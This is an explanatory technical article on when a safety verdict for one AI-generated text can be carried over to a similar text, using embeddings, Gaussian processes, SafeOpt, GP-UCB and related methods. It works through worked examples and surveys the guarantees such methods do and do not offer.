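# When a safety judgment on one text can be carried over to a similar text

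## The problem and the basic tools

A safety judgment is a verdict or score, given by a person or a model, on how harmful a text is. Each judgment takes time or money, so people who test or moderate language models often judge a small number of texts and apply the verdicts to similar texts without judging those separately. A verdict applied this way is a carried-over judgment. Whether it deserves trust depends on what "similar" means and how one measures similarity.

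Take three pieces of advice that a chatbot might give a driver:

- A: Wait until the engine is cold before you open the radiator cap.
- B: Let the motor cool down fully, then unscrew the cap on the radiator.
- C: Wait until the engine is hot before you open the radiator cap.

Suppose someone has read A and judged it safe. The verdict can safely be carried over to B, which gives the same instruction in other words. It can't be carried over to C, which differs from A by one word, because a driver who follows C risks being sprayed in the face with boiling coolant. A reader who works this out by reading B and C has already judged them, so carrying over the verdict saves work only if some easier procedure can group B with A and exclude C. Comparing the wording doesn't help, because C shares eleven of its twelve words with A, while B shares only "the", "radiator" and "cap".

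A and C form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ by a small edit but call for different safety judgments. Researchers build such pairs on purpose. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) introduces a test set that pairs each image with a safe and an unsafe prompt, which differ in exactly one word or number. Whether that change matters for safety depends on the image.

### Why carry a verdict over at all

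Human judgment is expensive even when the task is simple. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers $416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, or about 8.3 cents per comment. The language model GPT-5.2 did the same job for about a tenth of a cent per comment. A layperson can assess such short comments, but tasks that need a specialist cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours.

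A judge is any person or system that gives a safety judgment, such as a crowdworker, an oncologist or a language model. Often a model does most of the judging and people check a sample. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, GPT-4o judged the model outputs and eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them, a 5% sample. GPT-4o and the annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

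A guard model is a judge trained for this purpose. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one that reads a chatbot's reply as the chatbot writes it and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that the reply has turned unsafe. It takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on one H100 chip moderating 64 replies at once, so checking a 500-token reply takes under a fifth of a second.

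Even with guards this cheap, accuracy and volume are still reasons to carry verdicts over. The same guard averages 83.6 out of 100 on six English benchmarks of model replies, on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. Anyone who needs better verdicts still has to ration a better judge. Volume matters because OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them received one reply a day, and a reply cost no more to judge than a TikTok comment, the daily bill would be about $1 million with GPT-5.2 and $83 million with crowdworkers.

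Anyone testing a model before release cares about what it might write, not just text that already exists. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still too many for any judge to review.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this second situation. A single model output can take seconds to generate, human raters and model judges both cost money, and a full round of tests can take days of computing and cost thousands of dollars. The system, built at Google DeepMind, scores the model's replies to a few prompts and predicts the scores for the rest. It gets within 1% of the true overall score with 8 to 65 times fewer judged prompts than competing methods. However, errors on single prompts partly cancel in an average, which doesn't help a moderator who has to decide about one particular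 reply.

### Turning texts into positions

The procedure that takes less computation usually starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that related texts are close together. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) audits four embedding models, which produce between 384 and 2,048 numbers per text, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

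Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. If two texts have embeddings u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and the product of the lengths is 5 × 5 = 25, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A third text with embedding w = (4, −3) has a cosine similarity of 0 with u, because 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0.

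Theorems about smoothness usually use distance instead of cosine. If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the two measures are interchangeable, because the distance between two unit vectors is √(2 − 2 × cosine). For u and v that is √0.08, or about 0.28, and for u and w it is √2, or about 1.41. Because of the square root, vectors with a cosine close to 1 can still be noticeably far apart. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and 0.95 to a distance of 0.32, on a scale whose maximum is 2.

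Embeddings pick up meaning even when the wording differs. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) compared each of 78 short continuations with a paraphrase and with an unrelated continuation of similar length. The average cosine similarity was 0.861 for the paraphrases and 0.654 for the unrelated continuations.

The second figure, 0.654, is high for two unrelated texts, but what counts as high depends on the embedding model. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), random pairs of user queries average a cosine of about 0 in MiniLM and between 0.69 and 0.76 in gte-base. A cutoff of 0.55 is therefore workable in MiniLM, but in gte-base it would count practically every pair as a match. A model that does well on average can still fail on minimal pairs. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared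 a headline with its paraphrase and its negation, and eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was.

A kernel provides the rule for carrying a verdict from one text's position to another's. It is a function k(x, x') that sets how strongly the value at one text should inform the value at another. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) explains the underlying assumption that inputs close together probably have similar values, so a judged text near the new one is informative about it. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity can serve as the kernel. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), is more common, where d is the distance and ℓ is a length scale that the user sets or fits to data.

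The length scale controls how much the score of one text counts towards the prediction for another at a given distance. For u and v, where d² is 0.08, a length scale of 0.5 gives a kernel value of 0.85, so the score of one text counts heavily towards the other. A length scale of 0.1 gives 0.02 for the same distance, so it hardly counts. A Gaussian process is a model that uses a kernel and some observed scores to give a prediction and an uncertainty for every other text. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the kernel determines almost all of a Gaussian process's generalization properties. Guarantees for such predictions also need a limit on the safety score's RKHS norm, which measures how rough the score is relative to the kernel.

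### Three meanings of "similar"

Two texts can be similar in topic, in meaning, or in whatever determines whether they cause harm. A, B and C share a topic, but only A and B share a meaning. In this example, A and B also match in what determines harm, which is the engine's temperature when the cap comes off.

Annotators rate similarity on a standard scale from 0 to 5, which combines topic and meaning but does not account for harm. *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain* (2025) gives the full scale. A pair gets 1 if the sentences are not equivalent but are on the same topic, 3 if they are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing, and 5 if they mean the same thing. A and C could plausibly get a 3, even though the information that differs is the only thing that matters for safety. Cao objects that the scale is based mainly on topic and leaves out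 negation.

Harmful and harmless model replies about weapons, malware or drugs use much the same vocabulary. Lenin and colleagues say harm in these replies depends on operational specificity, actionability and the direction of intent. Hakimi and colleagues separated topic from harm by asking annotators whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. Annotators agreed more on the topic question (0.57 to 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the hostility question (0.43 to 0.49). So part of the difficulty is in judging harm, and a better embedding would not remove it.

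Even texts with the same meaning can need different verdicts. Lenin and colleagues point out that "Sure, here is the recipe" may be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. This is true even though two identical replies have a cosine of exactly 1. The judge can read the prompt along with the reply for context, but the prompt may then outweigh the reply. Lenin and colleagues gave their guard matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt. An early version handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it had learned to judge the prompt, and they needed a second round of training to correct this.

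A result about prompts may not hold for outputs. A prompt asking for arson techniques is harmful, but a reply to it is safe if it refuses or explains how fire investigators work.

Carrying verdicts over requires only that texts close to each other have the same verdict. Safe texts can still be far apart, as a lullaby and a note on tax deadlines may be. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a similarity cutoff can fail to meet this requirement. It studies semantic caches, which save computing by reusing a stored answer when a new query resembles an old one. Suppose the stored answer is right for one new query and wrong for another. If the second query scores at least as high as the first, every cutoff that admits the first also admits the second. Likewise, in the radiator example, if an embedding model places C closer to A than B is, no cutoff can let B inherit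 A's verdict while excluding C.

### Two errors and their costs

If C inherits A's verdict, an unsafe text passes as safe, which is a false acceptance. The opposite mistake is a needless rejection. If the judge had seen C first and called it unsafe, A might have inherited that verdict, and the driver would have lost good advice. Tightening the standard for acceptance reduces false acceptances but adds needless rejections, so one error rate is not very informative without the other. Kadadekar therefore sets each method's threshold so that about 5% or 10% of unsafe replies get through, then compares how many safe replies each method accepts.

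Needless rejections most hurt people with good reasons to ask about dangerous things, such as a nurse who needs overdose thresholds or an engineer patching a security hole. Developers treat such rejections as a defect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for instance, lists as one merit of its guard model that it reduces "over-defense", the flagging of harmless prompts that contain unsafe-looking cues. Still, a person whose request is rejected can usually rephrase it, complain or look elsewhere.

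Some false acceptances cannot be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. They study an agent choosing actions, and they score it by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance at every step has an average error of only one in a thousand, which would look excellent, but it has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

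How sure one must be that a text is safe before accepting it depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a needless rejection. Let p be the probability that the text is unsafe, F the loss from a false acceptance and N the loss from a needless rejection. Accepting the text has the lower expected loss when p × F is less than (1 − p) × N, that is, when p is below N/(F + N). If the two losses are equal, the limit is 50%. If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%, so a safe verdict on a similar text justifies acceptance only if it leaves less than a 1% chance that the new text is unsafe.

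Rejecting every doubtful text doesn't solve the problem, because unsafe texts are often rare and most of the rejected texts may be safe. Suppose one reply in a thousand is unsafe, and a procedure misjudges 5% of unsafe replies and 5% of safe ones. Out of a million replies, it lets through 50 unsafe ones and blocks 49,950 safe ones. The remaining option is to pay for a new judgment, and researchers disagree about how often similarity makes that unnecessary.

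Huang and colleagues count a prompt that resembles known failures as a likely failure, without evaluating it further. Zhang and colleagues, writing about stored answers, deny that similarity alone is enough to carry a judgment over, because an embedding may have lost the detail that decides whether the old answer still holds. Plaut and colleagues use similarity to decide when an agent can rely on a mentor's earlier advice and when it has to ask again.

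## The theoretical case: what a smooth safety function would guarantee

The argument for letting a few judgments cover many texts assumes that a text's safety score changes only gradually as its embedding changes. If that is true, and the user knows how fast the score can change, a judgment on one text limits the possible scores of nearby texts. Each unjudged text gets a range that must contain its score, and a text whose whole range is on the safe side can pass without a judge. The number of texts doesn't matter, because the argument covers regions of the embedding space. A verdict on one reply about radiator caps would extend to every text close enough to it, including texts that no model has written yet.

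Statisticians and engineers worked out this theory for problems such as reading temperature sensors and choosing electrical stimulation for spinal injuries. In the examples below, f(x) is the true safety score of a model output x, positive if x is safe and negative if it is unsafe. The algebra would be the same for prompts or user posts.

### One judgment and its neighbours

A Gaussian process begins with a prior, which here gives every text a predicted score of 0 and a variance of k(x, x). Suppose a judge then scores some texts, and each reported score is the true score plus random noise with variance λ. The updated prediction for any text x is the posterior mean,

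μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

and the uncertainty about it is the posterior variance,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y lists the reported scores, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each judged text, K is the table of kernel values among the judged texts, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the reported scores. The variance is its prior value minus the reduction in uncertainty about x that comes from the judged texts. The second formula doesn't include y, so the uncertainty depends on which texts the judge read and not on the scores it gave them.

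Suppose only one text has been judged, with a reported score of +1 and a noise variance of 0.01. With embeddings of length 1 and a linear kernel, k is the cosine similarity s and the prior variance is 1. The two formulas then give μ = s/1.01 and σ² = 1 − s²/1.01. A confidence band runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where σ is the standard deviation and β sets how cautious the band is. With β = 2, the rule is to accept a text if its lower bound, μ − 2σ, is above zero.

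| Similarity to the judged text | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 | −0.42 | 2.00 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

The safe verdict carries over to the text at 0.96 but not to the one at 0.80. The predicted score at 0.80 is well above zero, but a prediction based on one judgment is too uncertain at that distance. The lower bound crosses zero at a similarity of about 0.90.

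If the true score were a random draw from this Gaussian process, the text at 0.96 would have about a 0.07% chance of being unsafe and the text at 0.80 about a 10% chance. Only the first text qualifies under the 1% limit from the previous section.

Asking the judge to read the same text again hardly helps. Endless repetition would remove the noise completely, but at a similarity of 0.96 it would still leave a standard deviation of 0.28, because the remaining doubt comes from the difference between the two texts. Judging a different text helps much more. Suppose the new text has a similarity of 0.80 to each of two judged texts, both scored +1, which have a similarity of 0.60 to each other. The prediction becomes 0.99, the standard deviation 0.45 and the lower bound 0.09, so the two judgments together justify accepting the new text, though neither would alone. If the two judged texts were near-copies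 with a similarity of 0.90, the lower bound would still be negative, at −0.31.

### What the smoothness bound rules out

The example assumed that the true score suits the kernel. To get a guarantee, the theory treats the true score as a fixed, unknown function f instead of a random draw, and limits how rough f can be.

Every kernel comes with a family of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The basic members are weighted sums of kernel values, f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …, and the rest are limits of such sums. The squared RKHS norm of a sum is the total of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. A larger norm means a rougher function, and the theory requires an upper bound B on the norm.

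With the linear kernel, every function in the family has the form f(x) = w·x for some fixed list of weights w, and its norm is the length of w. Two texts at distance d can then differ in score by at most B × d. The embeddings u and v from the previous section have a cosine of 0.96 and a distance of 0.28. A function needs a norm of only 1.01 to score both texts +1, but at least 7.07 to score one +1 and the other −1. At a cosine of 0.99, the second norm rises to 14.1.

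Assuming B = 5 therefore means assuming that no two texts with a cosine of 0.96 or more have scores of +1 and −1. The theory is strong because this assumption excludes close minimal pairs in advance. The user has to supply B before seeing the scores, which Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, call "highly unrealistic" for an unknown function.

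### What beta contains

The multiplier β = 2 in the example was a convention. A band with a proof behind it has to contain f for every text at once and after every round of judging, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version of β that users can compute. When the noise level in the model matches the real noise, it comes to

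β = B + √(2g + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The first term allows for the roughness of f, and the second for unlucky noise in the scores. The quantity g is the information gain, which *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Krause and colleagues, 2010) defines as the reduction in uncertainty about f from seeing the scores. For a Gaussian process it equals ½ ln det(I + K/λ), so, like the variance, it depends only on which texts the judge has read.

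In the running example, the first judgment has an information gain of 2.31. A second judgment adds 2.31 if the new text is at a right angle to the first, 1.14 if their similarity is 0.96, and 0.34 if the judge rereads the first text. The maximum information gain, γₙ, is the most that judgments on any choice of n texts could yield under a given kernel. If γₙ levels off early as n grows, a few judgments provide most of the information available.

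The formula's guarantee makes acceptance harder. After one judgment, with B = 1 and δ = 5%, β is 4.26. This reduces the lower bound for the text with similarity 0.96 from 0.36 to −0.31, and raises the similarity needed for acceptance from 0.90 to about 0.98. B = 1 is a generous assumption, because no linear function with a smaller norm can give any text a score of +1.

More judgments narrow the band, and how many are needed depends heavily on how many numbers describe each text. Suppose harm were a linear function of five numbers, and a judge scored five texts whose embeddings were all at right angles to one another. The standard deviation would drop to 0.10 for every possible text, and β would be 6.4. Those five judgments would determine every text's score to within ±0.64, so any text with a predicted score above 0.64 could pass.

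With 384 numbers per text, the size of the smallest embeddings that Kadadekar audited, 384 such judgments would also bring the standard deviation down to 0.10 everywhere. But β would be about 43 and the band ±4.3, which is too wide to be useful for scores around 1. The band is this wide because noise can cause errors in many more directions, and for some possible text those errors add up. Narrowing the band to ±0.2 would take about a thousand judgments per direction, or about 384,000 in total, which is still very few compared with the number of possible texts.

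Programmers often skip the formula and set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random one-variable functions, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy observations. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, though this varied widely between functions. So accepting the text at 0.96 in the table is a reasonable bet if the prior is right, but it has no worst-case guarantee.

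### SafeOpt: growing a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used such bands in a procedure called SafeOpt. It is meant to find the best option in a set, such as the most effective stimulation for a patient, without ever trying any whose value is below a safety threshold h. Applied to texts, with h = 0, it would work as follows.

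1. Start with a seed set of texts already known to be safe.
2. Compute the confidence band for every text. Keep only the part that agrees with all earlier bands, so that the range for a text can shrink but never grow. Call its lower end ℓ(x) and its upper end u(x).
3. Expand the safe set. A new text x′ joins if some text x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them and L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the score can change per unit of distance.
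4. Within the safe set, mark the texts that might have the highest score. Also mark those that could bring new texts into the set if their scores turned out as high as u(x) allows.
5. Of all the marked texts, judge the one with the widest band. Update the Gaussian process and return to step 2.

In the table, the judged text has a lower bound of 0.79. If L is 2, step 3 admits every text within a distance of about 0.4, which means a cosine of 0.92 or more. If the procedure then judges an admitted text that has a cosine of 0.96 with the first, and it also scores about +1, step 3 also admits that text's neighbours, some of which have a cosine of only 0.77 with the original. Repeating this can extend the safe set far from the original text, although each step is short.

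The safety half of the proof assumes that the bands are right, so the true score f(x) is at least ℓ(x). By the Lipschitz condition, f(x′) is at least f(x) − L × d(x, x′), and therefore at least ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′). Step 3 has checked that this lower bound is at least h, so f(x′) is too. This reasoning covers every text in the safe set, judged or not, so it proves that carried-over judgments can be sound.

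The theorem needs all of the following:

- The set of options is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition.
- The squared RKHS norm of f is at most B, and the user knows B. (Sui and colleagues bound the square, where the formula for β above uses the norm itself.)
- The score f has Lipschitz constant L for the chosen distance, and the user knows L.
- The judge's errors average zero whatever has happened before, and they never exceed a known size.
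- The seed set contains at least one text, and every text in it really is safe.
- The user computes β from B, δ, the number of rounds and the maximum information gain.

Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every option SafeOpt tries is safe. With the same probability, after a number of rounds specified by the theorem, it finds an option within a chosen margin ε of the best one it could safely reach. The 1 − δ applies to the whole run, so the risk doesn't build up with each trial.

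Tokmak and colleagues show that B can replace L if distance is defined by the kernel, which for cosine similarity gives the ordinary distance between unit vectors. The condition on the judge's errors is harder to meet. It rules out consistent errors, such as a guard model always missing insults written in code, because these don't average out over more texts.

The original formula for β is also very conservative. For the one-judgment example with B = 1 and δ = 5%, it gives a multiplier above 100, so even the band at the judged text would include negative scores. Fiedler and colleagues note that bounds like this can prevent exploration altogether, and that as far as they know, every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb instead. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function with β = 2, it tried an unsafe option in 2,862 runs.

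"Safely reach" is also a restriction. If all the seed texts concern car repair, the safe set can spread to lullabies only through a chain of safe texts with small enough gaps between them. If unsafe texts or a stretch with no texts break the chain, the lullabies stay outside the safe set even though they are harmless. SafeOpt's errors are therefore mostly needless rejections. Adding a lullaby to the seed set would fix this one.

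Sui and colleagues' test on film ratings is the closest they come to text embeddings. They used the MovieLens data, in which 943 customers rated 1,682 films, and described each film by 20 numbers fitted to the ratings of a training group. They related the films with a linear kernel and set the threshold at the average rating. For one customer, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the customer had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the customer had rated above the threshold. Across the test customers, it very rarely recommended a film below the threshold.

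That is encouraging, since the set-up uses a linear kernel on lists of numbers, as in the worked example. But the film vectors came from ratings, the same quantity that SafeOpt had to predict, so two films were close because the same people liked them. A general text embedding isn't built from judgments of harm, so it would have to be fitted to safety judgments to have the same advantage.

SafeOpt was built for problems where a trial itself can do harm, as when a doctor tries a stimulation that hurts the patient. With text, a judge can read an unsafe reply before any user sees it. Someone who only wants to extend verdicts could therefore also judge texts outside the safe set, including likely failures, and would learn faster. The expansion rule is still useful in that case, but the ban on unsafe trials matters only when trying a text means sending it to someone.

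Sui and colleagues mention that in practice users can also drop the Lipschitz condition and certify any option whose own lower bound is above h. We used this approach in the worked example.

### GP-UCB: a guarantee that allows unsafe trials

SafeOpt's bands come from GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues analysed. Both methods address a kernel bandit problem, in which a learner picks options one at a time and uses each result to predict the others. GP-UCB always picks the option with the highest upper bound, μ(x) + βσ(x) in the notation used here. This favours options with high predicted values and options with uncertain ones.

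In the table, GP-UCB would choose the text at 0.80 over the text at 0.96 because its upper bound is higher (2.00 versus 1.54). The acceptance rule would favor the text at 0.96. Both rules use the same prediction and uncertainty, but greater uncertainty makes GP-UCB more likely to choose a text and the acceptance rule less likely to accept it.

The guarantee for GP-UCB limits cumulative regret, which is the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best possible score and the score of the option chosen. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, with high probability, cumulative regret after T rounds grows roughly no faster than √(T × β² × γ), where γ is the maximum information gain over those rounds. For common kernels this bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

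A low average error doesn't rule out a catastrophe. If each dangerous reply adds one unit of regret, and the number of dangerous replies grows like the square root of all replies sent, the average regret goes to zero while the number of people harmed rises without limit. The theorem allows this. In the film test, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation to the *Return of the Jedi* customer was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which fell below the threshold. Over all customers, GP-UCB broke the safety rule much sooner than SafeOpt did.

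The bounds are also less informative for long embeddings. With a linear kernel, the bound on cumulative regret after T rounds grows like d√T, where d is the number of entries in the embedding. If scores lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only when T is larger than d². For 384 entries, that is about 147,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the squared exponential kernel, the bound contains (log T) to the power d + 1, which is enormous for embeddings this long. These are worst-case bounds, and a learner may do far better on a problem where only a few directions matter.

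Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) later combined the two aims in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, which develops a safe variant of GP-UCB for problems where both the payoff and the safety constraint are draws from Gaussian processes. *TextBO* (2025) applies the theory of upper bounds to language. It improves prompts by editing them in words, and its main theorem shows that the edits follow the same direction in embedding space as an upper-bound method would. The method is meant to save evaluations and doesn't address safety.

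### GAMBITTS: a bandit over generated text

*Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) describes GAMBITTS, a system that applies a bandit to the embeddings of text a language model has just written. It was designed for health apps that send people encouraging messages. The app can choose the language model's prompt but can't control what the model writes. An ordinary bandit would record only which prompt was used and how good the result was. GAMBITTS also uses the embedding of the message itself, so the result of a message written under one prompt can improve its estimate for another.

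In each round, the system observes the user's situation, such as location and recent step count, and picks a prompt from a fixed list. The language model writes a message, the app delivers it, and the system records a reward, such as how active the user is afterwards. GAMBITTS keeps two models. The first predicts which embeddings a prompt tends to produce in a given situation, and the second predicts the reward from the embedding. GAMBITTS chooses prompts by Thompson sampling. It randomly draws one plausible version of each model, with versions the data support better more likely to be drawn, and picks the prompt that is best under that draw. A variant of GAMBITTS learns the first model in advance by running the language model many times without sending users the messages.

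Brooks and colleagues prove regret bounds for both versions. For an ordinary Thompson sampler, the bound grows with √(C × K × T), where C is the number of user situations, K the number of prompts and T the number of rounds. For the version trained in advance, with a reward that is linear in the embedding and a good enough first model, the bound grows with d√T, where d is the length of the embedding, and doesn't depend on the number of prompts. If the randomness of the generated text and the randomness of the user's response contribute equally, GAMBITTS has the better bound when d is less than 2√(C × K). An embedding of five numbers meets this condition once there are seven combinations of situation and prompt, while one of 384 numbers needs about 37,000. This again favours a few well-chosen numbers over a long general-purpose embedding.

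All these bounds assume that the system uses the correct embedding, one that captures everything about the message that affects the reward. Brooks and colleagues called this assumption "quite strong" and tested what happens without it. They built a simulation from the 2023 Intern Health Study, a project on the mental health of medical interns, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the messages. Reward in the simulation depended only on how optimistic a message was, but they gave GAMBITTS other measures in place of optimism.

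GAMBITTS still did well when the substitute correlated strongly with optimism. Its performance worsened as the correlation fell, and at low correlations it could do worse than the ordinary bandit that ignored the text. A poor embedding can be worse than none because the system generalises between messages along a dimension that has little to do with the outcome. By analogy, an embedding that tracks topic but not harm could lead to worse safety judgments than treating every text as unrelated. The simulation measured rewards, though, and did not include judgments of harm.

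GAMBITTS delivers every message that the language model writes. Brooks and colleagues say that some applications will need safety checks or content filters before delivery, and that adding them may require new variants of the method and new theory.

### Whether anyone has proved this for language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proof of a SafeOpt-type guarantee for language-model outputs, meaning a theorem that certifies a set of unjudged outputs as safe because they are similar to judged ones. Several papers from 2026 prove related results.

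The nearest result is in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a language model in training, where people compare its replies and rate their harmlessness. Each setting of the model's parameters is a policy, and training moves from one policy to the next. The method starts from a policy that meets the harmlessness limits with a margin, much like a seed set. It estimates the remaining margin cautiously and takes steps too small to use it up. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the limits, including the slightly altered ones it tries along the way. In a language-model experiment, the method kept a positive margin throughout, while an existing method repeatedly violated the limits.

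The limits apply to a policy's average harmlessness, so a policy can meet them and still write some dangerous replies. The smoothness also concerns changes in the policy's parameters rather than in a text. Chen and colleagues need to know how fast average harmlessness changes with the parameters, and they derive this from a standard condition on how fast the probabilities of replies change. A small change in the parameters makes each reply slightly more or less likely, so the average moves slightly too. No comparable derivation exists for two neighbouring texts, because changing "cold" to "hot" replaces one reply with another. The theorem requires many human judgments. Their number includes a term d⁵/ε⁷, where d is the number of parameters and ε the permitted error. With a thousand parameters and an error of 0.1, that term is 10²², ignoring constants.

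Two other approaches avoid smoothness by sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful output to one fixed prompt. It starts from a classical method in which a judge labels many sampled outputs. If 1,000 samples are all harmless, the probability of harm is below about 0.53% with 99% confidence. The paper's own method searches for harmful outputs and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm that is certain to be correct if the judge is. Once the beginning of an output is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful without further judging. This follows from the paper's definition of harm, not from similarity between the texts.

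*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a text-generation method that checks each claim in a reply as the model writes it, and goes back to rewrite any claim that a guard model flags. The paper uses a calibration sample to compute an upper limit on the risk, which holds with high probability. Risk is defined as the guard model's score, so the certificate doesn't cover harms that the guard model fails to detect.

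In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) treat the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a continuous flow, and assume a smooth (twice-differentiable) toxicity score. Under these and some further conditions, they prove that a controller can keep the model's internal state at a set distance from the toxic region. They state that the guarantees are about this idealised model and its score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

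*BarrierSteer* (2026), which also steers a model's internal states towards a safe region, explains why it offers no worst-case guarantee for text. Such a guarantee would need a classifier whose safe region matched the safety of the text for every possible prompt and output. No classifier learned from examples can certify every output, because there are far more possible outputs than examples in any safety dataset. Even when an internal state looks safe, later layers can turn it into unsafe text.

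## The practical case: judging new content by its nearest labelled examples

Several companies have built or tested systems that judge content by its resemblance to labelled examples. None has a guarantee of the kind described above, so the case for them rests on measured accuracy. Most of the measurements were made on prompts, user posts and videos, and few on chatbot replies.

### ProEval: predicting scores on unjudged prompts

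ProEval, the Google DeepMind system mentioned earlier, uses a Gaussian process to predict a prompt's score, which is 1 if the tested model fails on the prompt and 0 if it succeeds. Huang and colleagues offer a score kernel, which uses other models' results on the same prompts, and a text kernel, which uses embeddings.

The score kernel is the covariance between two prompts' scores across earlier models. Suppose four earlier models have answered prompts P, Q and R. Two of them failed on P and Q but succeeded on R, and the other two did the reverse. The kernel value is 1/3 for P and Q, and −1/3 for P and R. If a new model fails on P, the predicted chance of failure rises for Q and falls for R, whatever the prompts are about.

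If every earlier model succeeded on a prompt, this kernel's value between that prompt and all prompts is zero, so the system predicts success there with no uncertainty. A new model could still fail on that prompt, but the prediction would give no reason to check.

The text kernel also covers prompts that no model has answered. It applies a Matérn kernel to embeddings from OpenAI. The Matérn kernel is related to the squared exponential but allows rougher functions. In a tuned version, a small extra network adjusts the embeddings to fit past scores.

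To estimate a model's overall failure rate, ProEval averages the predicted scores over all prompts. It picks the prompt whose judgment would most reduce the uncertainty of that average. To find failures, it considers only prompts whose upper bound, μ + βσ, reaches a failure threshold, and picks the most uncertain of them. It can also show these prompts to a language model and ask it for harder ones.

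The reported 8- to 65-fold reduction in judged prompts comes from testing one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks. Only one of the four, a set of online comments called Jigsaw, concerns safety. With the score kernel, one or two judged prompts were often enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point of its true value.

Huang and colleagues also compared the kernels on nine benchmarks, judging 1% of the prompts in each. On the four safety benchmarks, the tested model acts as a judge and fails when its label differs from the human one, so these results measure how often a judge makes mistakes rather than how often a model writes something harmful. The table gives the error, in percentage points, in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

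| Benchmark | Random sampling | Score kernel | Tuned text kernel | Raw text kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: DICES (chatbot conversations) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
| Safety: DIVE (image generation) | 10.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Safety: Jigsaw (online comments) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Safety: ToxicChat (chatbot users' messages) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| Reasoning: GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 17.7 |
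| Reasoning: GSM8K (school maths) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Knowledge: MMLU (law questions) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
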